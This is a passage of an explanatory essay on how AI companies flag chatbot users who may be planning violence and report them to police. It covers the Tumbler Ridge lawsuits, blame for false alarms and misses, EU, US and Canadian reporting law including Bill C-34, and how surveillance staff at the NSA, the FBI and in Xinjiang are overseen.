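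OpenAI has also added some steps that do not involve the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence. Unlike a reviewer, a parent can look in the teenager's bedroom and knows whether there is a gun at home. But a parent may also be the intended victim. In Tumbler Ridge, the attacker's mother was one of the two people who died at home.

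A reporting threshold matters only for conversations that the company examines. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under contracts that largely prevent OpenAI's staff from seeing the content. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but someone in the industry told Mother Jones that they are often "a total blind spot". A threat assessor who had recently handled about half a dozen cases involving chatbots said most concerned possible violence at corporate workplaces.

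## Who answers for a false alarm or a missed attack?

Suppose an AI company's software flags a user who is planning a shooting, a reviewer closes the case, and the user kills six people. The reviewer had ten minutes for the file because her manager had hired too few staff. Most of her queue was crime stories because the designers had built software that couldn't tell fiction from plans. The company's leaders had approved criteria that limited escalation to imminent threats. All of these people contributed to the miss without doing anything very unusual.

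The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for a person's conduct, and that test gives odd results here. If either more time or looser criteria would have been enough on its own to catch the user, the manager and the leaders each caused the deaths. If both changes were needed, neither the manager nor the leaders caused the deaths, because correcting only one mistake would not have prevented them.

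Compensation can be decided separately from blame. An employer normally has to pay for harm caused by its staff's negligence at work, so the victims' families could win damages from the company without anyone deciding that the reviewer deserved to lose her job.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the human operator closest to it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. In her account, this protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

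One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and much of the early blame went to them.

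The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. An Uber self-driving test car hit her while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

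The driver was clearly at fault, but Elish's argument still holds if operators' share of the blame exceeds their share of control. Uber had assigned one person to watch for something that almost never happened, and psychologists had known since Mackworth's clock test that people do this badly.

Operators aren't always the only people held responsible. After Hawaii's false missile alert, the officer who sent it lost his job and the head of the agency resigned. Accident investigators can also check whether other people with the same training, in the same position, would have done the same thing, which the psychologist James Reason calls the substitution test. If an alarm reviewer wrongly closes a file, the agency can easily run this test by mixing the file into the queues of ten colleagues who don't know the outcome. If seven of them also close it, replacing the reviewer will achieve very little,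 and the agency should look at its criteria.

### Blaming the machine

The opposite worry is that people escape responsibility by blaming the computer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The computer is a plausible scapegoat because it often did play some part in the harm. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argues that an interface can also act as a "moral buffer", because people feel less responsible for a decision that a machine appears to have made.

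In the same case, managers can defer to a machine and the people nearest to it can take the blame. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its faulty accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. Managers relied on the software's record to avoid asking whether they were wrong, and some of the branch operators went to prison.

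An alarm system makes it easy for each party to shift responsibility to another. The police can cite the alarm to explain an armed response, and the vendor can reply that its software only sends images to people, who make the decision. After the Kenwood incident, in which a student was handcuffed, the vendor said that its process had worked as intended. That may be true of each component, but it does not excuse what happened to the student.

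Holding people to account seems to make them more careful, but the effect depends on what they have to justify. In a later version of their flight-simulator experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer automation-bias errors. Making students answer for other parts of the task did not help in the same way. A reviewer who has to justify only how many files she closes an hour will presumably work faster but no more accurately.

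### How blame moves the threshold

A missed attack leads to deaths, an inquiry and perhaps a lawsuit, while a false alarm usually means a few unpleasant hours for someone the public never hears about. The reviewer therefore has a reason to escalate weak cases, and the cost rule shows how far her decisions can then depart from what the public needs.

Under that rule, it is right to pass a case on when the odds of a threat exceed F ÷ M, the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. But the reviewer feels only part of each harm. Let *a* be the share of a false alarm's harm that comes back to her, and *b* the share of a miss. If she looks after herself, she will pass a case on when

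odds of a threat > (*a* ÷ *b*) × (F ÷ M)

If a reviewer bears the same share of the harm from a needless police visit as from a missed attacker, her interest coincides with the public's, even if both shares are tiny. But suppose a missed attacker is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, and she bears 10% of the harm from a miss but only 1% of the harm from a needless visit. Her threshold for sending police is then about a tenth of the public's.

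| Odds that the user is an attacker | Better for the public | Better for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 to 1,000 | Report | Report |
| Between 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 10,000 | Don't report | Report |
| Worse than 1 to 10,000 | Don't report | Don't report |

If 5,001 users fall in the middle row and one of them is an attacker, reporting them all leads to 5,000 needless visits to prevent a harm equal to 1,000 visits, so the public loses. But the reviewer gains, because she bears the equivalent of 50 visits and avoids the equivalent of 100.

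This example assumes that a report always stops the attack. If reports stop attacks only half the time, the public's threshold doubles to 1 to 500, because each report does half as much good. The reviewer's threshold may not change, because once she has told the police, a later attack is their failure rather than hers, whether or not they could have prevented it.

Decision makers can also be biased towards waiting too long. If a health commissioner closes a railway station over a harmless soil bacterium, the newspapers will report it, so *a* is large for her. AI companies were probably in a similar position before February 2026. Nobody had yet publicly blamed an AI company for staying silent about a mass shooter, while reporting an innocent customer could have embarrassed the company. The Tumbler Ridge shooting greatly increased *b*, and companies may now err towards reporting.

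Reporting of child sexual exploitation provides some evidence of what happens downstream when that pressure is strong. US law requires online providers to report apparent cases that they become aware of, and they can be fined if they don't. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford (2024) interviewed companies, police officers and staff of the American clearing house that receives the reports. They found that officers were overwhelmed, and that many reports lacked the details needed to tell an urgent case from a widely shared meme. An officer who can't rank the reports may reach the child in danger too late. The comparison is imperfect, but reports of violent intent are, if anything, harder to sort, because a violent story isn't illegal in itself, as an abusive image often is.

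### What the flagged person is owed

One way to correct the bias is to give people harmed by false alarms a way to complain. Danielle Citron, a law professor, made this case in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American agencies were using software to end people's welfare benefits and to match travellers with the no-fly list. The US Constitution entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government takes away certain interests, and Citron argued that automation had weakened both. A notice is of little use if nobody can explain the decision, and a hearing offers little protection if the presiding official assumes that the computer is right.

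Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also proposed that officials who hear appeals learn about automation bias and explain in detail any reliance on the computer's output. She argued that agencies should automate fixed rules but leave decisions that call for discretion to people. Judging whether a message shows a credible intention to kill takes a great deal of discretion, so by her argument a person should do it.

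American courts decide how much process someone is due by weighing three factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and how much it would burden the government. Citron pointed out that software increases the benefit of a safeguard, because an error in code found in one person's case can affect thousands of others.

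Rahinah Ibrahim's case shows how long a correction can take without such safeguards. In 2004 an FBI agent misread the instructions on a form and so put Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued, but the government resisted for years, citing secrecy, and a judge did not order it to correct its records until 2014. The agent had learned of his mistake only months before that order, when lawyers questioned him, although a single conversation with him in 2005 could have settled the matter.

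Telling an attacker that reviewers have flagged him may help him, which is a reason to delay notice rather than withhold it permanently. Under American law, the person named in a wiretap order normally gets notice within 90 days of the order's end, unless a judge agrees to postpone it. A similar rule could work for people whom a company reported and the police cleared.

For now, Citron's proposals would not cover those people. The constitutional guarantee of due process binds governments, not private companies, so it doesn't apply to a company that sends a user's chats to the police. It does apply to the police, but they don't need to hold a hearing before knocking on someone's door.

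### European rules on human review

European passengers have stronger protection. On 21 June 2022, in case C-817/19, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the passenger-data directive against a challenge by a Belgian human-rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, but read it narrowly. The directive already required staff to check every match individually. The court added that national law must give them clear rules for these checks, and that each unit must set objective criteria so that reviewers treat similar cases alike. The authorities must give the reviewer's conclusion preference over the software's.

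The court also barred systems that learn and change their own criteria without human intervention. Part of its reasoning was that travellers can't challenge a result if nobody can find out why the program flagged them. A traveller who goes to court must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work. The judge must be able to examine them, and so must the traveller, except where state security is at stake.

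This provides much of what Citron wanted, but travellers can contest a match only if they know about it, and most of those whom the software flags and a reviewer clears will never find out.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will extend human checks to many other systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including several used by police and border authorities. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. If a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border control.

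These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses relevant here. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it does not cover missile warning or an intelligence service's search for terrorists. It may also not cover gun-detecting cameras, because they look for an object and do not identify anyone.

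In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. This shift gives Elish's crumple zone a legal basis. The Court of Justice's requirements are less open to Green's objection than Article 14, because they require agencies to give reviewers criteria and bar software that nobody can explain. But neither guarantees reviewers enough time or any evidence beyond what the system used.

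### Laws on telling the police

The law on reporting a threat varies a great deal from one place to another.

| Law | Status | What it means for someone who learns of a threat to life |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Applies to all hosting services since 17 February 2024 | The company must promptly tell the authorities |
| German Criminal Code, section 138 | In force | Anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder in time to prevent it must report it |
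| United States, 18 USC 2702(b)(8) | Emergency exception dates from 2001 | The company may tell the authorities |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | Before Parliament | The company must disclose how it decides whether to tell the police |

Article 18 sets a low threshold for reporting. A hosting company must report once it has information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely, even if the crime is not imminent. Lawyers can argue about whether a chatbot is a hosting service, meaning one that stores information at a user's request, but ChatGPT does store users' conversations and files. If that makes it a hosting service, OpenAI must report some European users whom it would not report under its own "imminent and credible" test.

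American federal law generally forbids communications companies to hand over the contents of messages voluntarily, with an exception for emergencies. A company may give them to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay". That wording fits a user who says he is loading a rifle much better than one who writes at length about shootings eight months before carrying one out. Whether the law applies to chatbots is unsettled, but a cautious company lawyer would probably assume that it does, which may help explain why companies' own tests require imminence.

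"Government agency" in that statute means an American agency, which may be why OpenAI's report on the Brazilian farmer and Anthropic's report on the South Korean user both went through the FBI.

The German provision would handle the problem of many hands awkwardly, because German criminal law punishes people and not companies. If the provision applied, the duty would fall on the reviewer who read the message, however little say she had in the company's criteria.

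None of these laws requires a company to search its users' messages for planned attacks, and there are good reasons not to require it. A general duty to search would amount to surveillance of everyone, and in some countries it could make the company an agent of the state and the evidence unusable in court. But because the duties begin only when a company learns of a threat, a company that reviews messages carefully takes on legal duties every day that it could avoid by not looking.

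### A therapist's duty, and whether companies should share it

The best-known duty to act on a threat comes from a California case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

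People normally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates an exception. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist in the case had told the police, but that was not necessarily enough to meet this duty.

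One argument for extending this duty to AI companies is that people confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, often sharing things nobody else knows. A company can also act on this information at little expense. A duty of reasonable care would make the company bear some of the harm from a miss, which would otherwise fall only on the victims. The "should conclude" part of the rule would reduce the incentive to remain ignorant, since a company could not defend itself by saying it had chosen not to look.

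One objection is that a therapist has examined the patient and can ask another question, while a reviewer has a few pages of text from a person she has never met. Another is that a therapist has dozens of patients, while a monitoring system covers hundreds of millions of people, so the same error rate would send the police to far more harmless people.

The duty also fits mass-casualty attacks poorly, because someone planning to attack a school or a concert often has no particular victim in mind. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court refused to apply it in the case of a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, because there was no identifiable victim to warn. California's statute now limits therapists' liability to threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

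Patients who expect a report may also stop confiding. The economist Griffin Edwards looked for signs of this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing American states that adopted mandatory duties to warn at different times. The duties were associated with a 5% increase in homicides. Therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, or patients may have kept quiet. States differ in many other ways that affect their homicide rates, so the figure is uncertain, but it gives reason to doubt that more reporting automatically means fewer deaths.

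A narrower duty would avoid much of this. It could apply once a trained person has read a user's messages and judged the danger serious, and it could let the company choose a proportionate response, such as contacting a threat-assessment team. This duty would exclude the thousands of software alarms nobody has read but still cover cases in which a company's own staff were worried and their superiors overruled them.

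### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

American courts may soon have to decide some of these questions in the seven lawsuits by families from Tumbler Ridge. To win on the claim that OpenAI should have reported the attacker, the families have to persuade a court that the company owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. They also have to show that a report would probably have prevented the deaths, which is hard because the police already knew the attacker. Their claim about the chatbot's design requires neither, but depends on what the chatbot told her and whether that contributed to the attack.

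Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page on which the American law firm invited victims' families to get in touch, asks whether OpenAI's policies took proper account of the risk of not reporting, or only of the risk of reporting too much. This is the central question, and in the terms of the cost rule it is whether OpenAI considered M at all or only F. The firm has an interest in the answer because it works for a share of any damages. But OpenAI's public explanation after the attack did dwell on the distress that needless police visits cause.

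In July, the government of British Columbia was also planning legal action against OpenAI over the failure to notify the police (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). By 21 September it was suing (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the case "highlights the urgent need for strong national safeguards".

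The lawsuits have already made OpenAI answer in one sense, by making the attacker's chats public. According to Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026), an article very critical of the company, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request for blanket secrecy and ordered the release of key transcripts. Lawsuits are much better at bringing records to light after missed attacks than after false alarms. Someone the police visited for an hour over a bad joke has little to claim in damages and may never find out who reported them.

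### Canada's Bill C-34

Two weeks after the shooting, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) urged the Canadian government to bring chatbots under the online-safety law it was preparing. The government introduced that law, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would not require a chatbot company to tell the police about anyone. Its main provisions on the subject are these:

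| Section | Provision |
|---|---|
| 12 | Companies need not search proactively for harmful content |
| 17 | A new Digital Safety Commission must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and what to send |
| 51 | If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must break off and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available |
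| 58 | A company must report its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances |
| 128 | A review must start within three years and recommend whether to make notification compulsory |

The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury. That threshold is very low, since it requires only suspicion of a risk and does not require the harm to be imminent. The Commission could recommend reporting in narrower circumstances, and would have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner first. A company would not break the law merely by ignoring the guidelines.

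Section 58 would add some of the detail missing from OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals, since the company would have to name the agencies it notified. The public would see less than the Commission, because the published version must leave out the circumstances of each notification. The section doesn't require information about what the police found, so even the Commission might not learn how many notifications were false alarms.

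The law professor Michael Geist argued for this approach before the government adopted it. Geist (2026) recalled that a 2021 proposal for compulsory monitoring and rapid reporting had drawn heavy criticism, partly because it would have encouraged companies to report too much. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026), written after the bill appeared, welcomed the government's decision not to make police reporting compulsory but argued that the bill as a whole left far too much to future regulations. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), likewise describes a duty to disclose policies instead of a duty to act.

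In *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article for the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the advocacy group Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that the bill's vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will still push companies to send false positives to the police. He is right that section 51 means monitoring, whatever section 12 provides, because a chatbot can't break off a conversation about killing someone unless software is scanning for one. But a company would be penalized for failing to interrupt the user, not for failing to call the police. Section 51 also requires that the user be directed to a crisis service, but not that the conversation be sent to anyone. The pressure to report would come mostly from lawsuits and bad publicity, which exist without the bill.

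The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists protection against unreasonable search as one of the rights involved. Yet the bill offers little to someone a company reports by mistake. If a social media company removes a user's post as an intimate image shared without consent, the user gets notice, a chance to respond and a right to reconsideration. A user reported to the police by a chatbot company gets none of these under the bill, though a visit from armed officers is surely worse than losing a post.

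As of 5 December 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. DLA Piper expects that it may take years for every provision to come into force. The review's recommendation on compulsory reporting could follow four years or more after that.

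In June, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that the online safety bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, after Mother Jones published its account of the attacker's chats, she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI does, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported. The province can't change the Code itself because criminal law is a federal matter in Canada.

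She might want a change because criminal negligence by omission, under the existing Code, requires a legal duty to act. A company with no duty to report can hardly commit it by staying silent, and Bill C-34 would not create that duty. The Code does already allow a court to find an organisation negligent even if no single employee was. Since 2004, a court has been able to add together the conduct of several employees, provided that the responsible senior officer also fell far below the expected standard. Parliament wrote that rule after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992 and prosecutors failed to convict anyone.

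## How can the people who run such a system be overseen?

Overseers try to catch mistakes and misconduct earlier than courts, which mostly deal with a mistake after it has caused harm. Overseers have to watch the staff as well as the software, because employees could misuse a system that can pick an attacker out of millions of people, for example to find a former girlfriend.

### Misuse by individuals

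The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, partly to find people planning attacks. In response to a senator's question about deliberate misuse, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 cases that investigators had confirmed since the start of 2003. In eight of them, the employee had looked up a spouse, a partner or a former partner. One man listened to women's phone calls for about five years. Another searched for an ex-girlfriend's six email addresses on his first day with access, and later testified that he had wanted to practise using the system.

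| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| An audit of search logs | 4 | Four days in one case, within about a year in the others |
| The employee's own admission, or a polygraph test | 5 | Up to seven years |
| A woman suspected that the man she was seeing was listening to her calls | 1 | About five years |
| Not stated | 2 | Unclear |

The log audits worked fastest, but they had apparently missed the five people in the second row. Twelve cases in a decade is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but the list would not include an employee who looked up a girlfriend, told nobody and passed the polygraph.

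Seven of the 12 resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. At least six cases went to the Justice Department, and the letter mentions no prosecution.

### Careless searches in large numbers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The data also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name or email address. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably narrow, and be based on specific facts that make a useful result likely.

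From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found more and more searches that failed this test. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that the lawyers traced many of them to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. The software also let staff search for many names in one batch, so one bad decision could produce many improper searches.

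In an April 2022 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and supervises this collection, put the number of improper searches at more than 278,000 (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023, *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*). The people FBI staff searched for without good reason included protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that wants Congress to require warrants.

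The government replied that all the violations in the opinion came before the FBI changed its software, training and rules in 2021 and 2022 (ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023)). Later reviews support the claim that those changes helped. But the court had already found the FBI's practices unlawful in 2018, and fixes made in 2019 had not solved the problem.

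Most of these FBI employees probably had no private motive. They could search the data in seconds and did not understand the rule, so an overseer who looked only for people spying on their spouses would have missed nearly all of the improper searches.

### When the abuse is the policy

Staff in the American cases broke the rules, but officials in Xinjiang, a region of western China, committed much worse abuses by following them. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on everyone in the region from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate. The government describes this as a fight against terrorism.

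In 2019, Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* described what researchers had learned by reverse engineering a copy of the police app. Much of the system seemed to consist of simple conditions. If someone was driving a car registered to another person, for example, an officer had to investigate. People also came under suspicion for using more electricity than normal, avoiding the front door, leaving their registered district without permission, or having any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

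Such signs hardly change the odds that a person is planning an attack, because so many harmless people show them. Almost everyone on the resulting lists would have been harmless even if the police had been looking only for attackers, and Human Rights Watch doubted that finding attackers was a central goal.

A leaked bulletin shows what happened to the people on the lists. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained it with other secret documents and published them in 2019. China called the documents fabricated, but experts consulted by the journalists judged them authentic, according to Catholic News Agency's *Leaked manuals detail regime at Chinese 'reeducation camps'* (2019). This bulletin, the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people in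 four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| What officials did | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Officers had to check each name before acting, yet they took one of the three measures against about 98% of the 18,904 people who were not in the second row. The bulletin doesn't report how many people officers cleared. The remaining 419 might include some of them, or the gap might be an error, since a few of the prefectures' figures in the English translation don't add up to the totals. By comparison, reviewers of passenger data in Germany dismissed 59% of cases in 2025.

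The party committee listed six problems with the week's checks. Most concerned people who were hard to trace or awkward to deal with, such as those who had moved away, used someone else's phone or died, as well as public officials and students. The committee did not list the checking of harmless people as a problem.

These officers worked under close supervision. The app recorded their location when they filed a report, scored their performance and let superiors assign them tasks. Officials who failed to carry out the campaign risked detention themselves. This supervision made them harsher, because their superiors wanted more detentions. Only someone outside that chain of command, such as an independent judge, could have countered this pressure, and nobody in Xinjiang had that power.

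### Is a human check any protection?

Ben Green's survey of 41 policies on human oversight helps explain why a human check can achieve so little. Some policies forbid decisions by software alone, but an agency can comply by having someone approve every result. Others let staff overrule the software, but experiments suggest that people often do so in the wrong cases. A third group requires "meaningful" human input without evidence that anyone knows how to produce it.

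Green thinks such policies also make faulty systems look acceptable, so he would replace them with oversight of the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its staff can do the checking it plans to assign them. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence and decide whether to allow the system. For an alarm system, the agency would have to test reviewers on realistic cases before buying the software.

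Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that oversight should be designed to allow for the overseers' own weaknesses. Democracies already assume that officials may be incompetent or self-interested, and limit them through fixed terms, shared decisions and a duty to give reasons. Laux would apply the same principles to people who oversee AI. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues list what such a person needs: the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. The Israeli surveillance soldiers understood what they saw but could not change the outcome. The Xinjiang officers had some power over each case, but their superiors gave them strong reasons to misuse it.

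The German passenger records are a good test of Green's view. Up to spring 2019, officers rejected nearly all of the software's matches, which spared many travellers a needless encounter with the police. Green could reply that this human check also let the government keep running software with very poor data. Both points seem right. If the government will run the system anyway, removing the reviewers would make it worse, but legislators should not treat their presence as proof that the system is good enough to run.

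Democratic approval has limits too. Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702 after public debate, and the improper searches continued for years. Some evidence about an alarm system also has to stay secret because attackers could use it, so a closed committee would have to do part of the review.

### What each tool can catch

Governments have several ways to oversee the staff of a monitoring system, and each has a different blind spot.

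| Tool | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | Private misuse, slips, searches without a reason | Mistakes both people make; orders from above |
| Access logs | Who searched for whom | Searches that leave no log |
| Court authorisation | Unlawful rules, or weak grounds if a judge sees each case | Violations that nobody reports to the court |
| Independent inspectors | Patterns across many secret files | Very rare errors; anything they lack the staff to read |
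| Appeals by people flagged | Errors about one person | Errors the person never hears of; missed attackers |
| Published statistics | Sudden changes in how staff use the system | Whatever the agency does not count |
| End dates for powers | Powers that have lost support | Abuses still secret when the vote comes |

#### Approval and logs

A second approver would have stopped many of the NSA cases, since few people would ask a colleague to approve a search for their own girlfriend. Since April 2024, American law has required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search Section 702 data for an American. The FBI at first let only lawyers approve these searches, and compliance improved. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General noted that the FBI later considered letting other supervisors approve them but decided against it for the time being.

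Approving a search takes time, which matters when an attack may be close. A system can allow an urgent search without approval if a second person reviews it the next day. This removes the delay, and a dishonest employee would still have to account for the search.

Logs cost little and can expose misuse years later, but they work only if every route to the data leaves a record. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that the FBI had a filtering tool that let staff search Section 702 data for information about Americans without logging the search. Nobody approved these searches in advance, recorded reasons for them, counted them or audited them. Just Security adds that the lawyers took several months to decide whether using the tool counted as searching, and that the tool stayed in use until early 2025.

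In March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly found that the FBI was using another tool of this kind, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The opinion is secret, so this account relies on press reports that the Brennan Center summarised. If it is accurate, the agencies repeated a mistake the court had already identified.

#### Courts

Once a year, the surveillance court reviews the agencies' rules and how staff have followed them. It does not approve each search or foreign target. In 2021 and 2022 it twice put off its decision, partly to get more information about the FBI's violations, and warned that it might limit how many FBI staff had access. It then approved the FBI's amended rules. But the court learns of violations mainly from government reports, so it can't respond to an improper search that the government has not noticed.

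A judge could also examine individual searches. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), a post for the digital-rights group EFF, reports that in April 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers was holding out for a warrant requirement. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told Congress in 2023 that such a requirement would amount to a ban because agents following an early lead rarely have enough evidence for a warrant.

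Judges could manage the number of requests if agents needed a warrant only to read what a search had found. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, and about 28% of them returned anything, so judges would receive at most about 2,100 requests a year, or about six a day.

Wray's other point is stronger. A warrant requires probable cause, which is much more evidence than the cost rule requires for a brief look at a file. Whether to require a warrant therefore depends on how much harm an agent does by reading an innocent person's messages. After 278,000 improper searches, it is reasonable to rate that harm higher than the FBI does.

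#### Inspectors

With enough staff, inspectors can read secret files and look for patterns that no single complaint would reveal. The FBI's internal audit office has been constantly understaffed, with more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would lose its separate status, and its head resigned the next month. The Justice Department's inspector general therefore recommended that the department's lawyers also keep reviewing every search for an American.

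Reviewing every search is possible only because there are now so few. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 7,413 searches reported for 2025 would take about 1,200 hours. The nearly three million reported for 2021 would have taken about 270 people a full year to review.

GAO (2026) found that the FBI relied on staff to report their own violations of the rules for "assessments", which are inquiries that agents can open without evidence of a crime. The FBI conceded that this probably undercounted violations, but it had not checked whether other tools could find the unreported ones. The Justice Department audits a sample of national security assessments at each field office, but only about once every four years.

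Overseers can also make staff too cautious. Several FBI employees and Justice Department lawyers told the inspector general that they were very worried about the fall in searches, because staff might be failing to run searches that would reveal a threat. Auditors see only the searches that staff ran, so they can punish staff for needless searches without noticing the ones staff failed to run. An agency could correct for this by also checking a sample of investigations for searches that staff should have run.

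#### Appeals

An appeal lets the agency hear from the one person who knows immediately that it has the wrong man. But an appeal can take years, as the case of Rahinah Ibrahim and the no-fly list showed, and most people whom a monitoring system flags never find out. European law partly solves this by letting people ask the national data-protection authority to check their data if the police refuse to show it to them. The authority may reveal only that it has made the check, so an attacker learns little, but it can order the police to correct an error.

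#### Published statistics

The FBI's published counts show that statistics can be useful but can also easily mislead. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from The Record, and the later ones from Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Reported searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
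| 2025 | 7,413 |

Searches of Section 702 data fell most after the changes of 2021 and 2022. One change required staff to choose to include that data in a search. Many earlier searches had probably included it without anyone particularly wanting it.

About 38% of searches returned something in 2024 and about 28% did in 2025, or about 2,100 searches each year. The extra searches in 2025 therefore seem to have returned almost nothing. But these figures leave out searches made with the filtering tools, and nobody knows how many there were. For the same reason, the inspector general's finding that improper searches had become much rarer applies only to the searches that reviewers could see.

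### An oversight board without its members

After the attacks of 2001, Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to check that counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It is meant to have five members, no more than three from one party, who can see classified files. In 2023, its three Democratic members recommended requiring the FBI to get court approval for its searches for Americans in Section 702 data, but the two Republicans disagreed.

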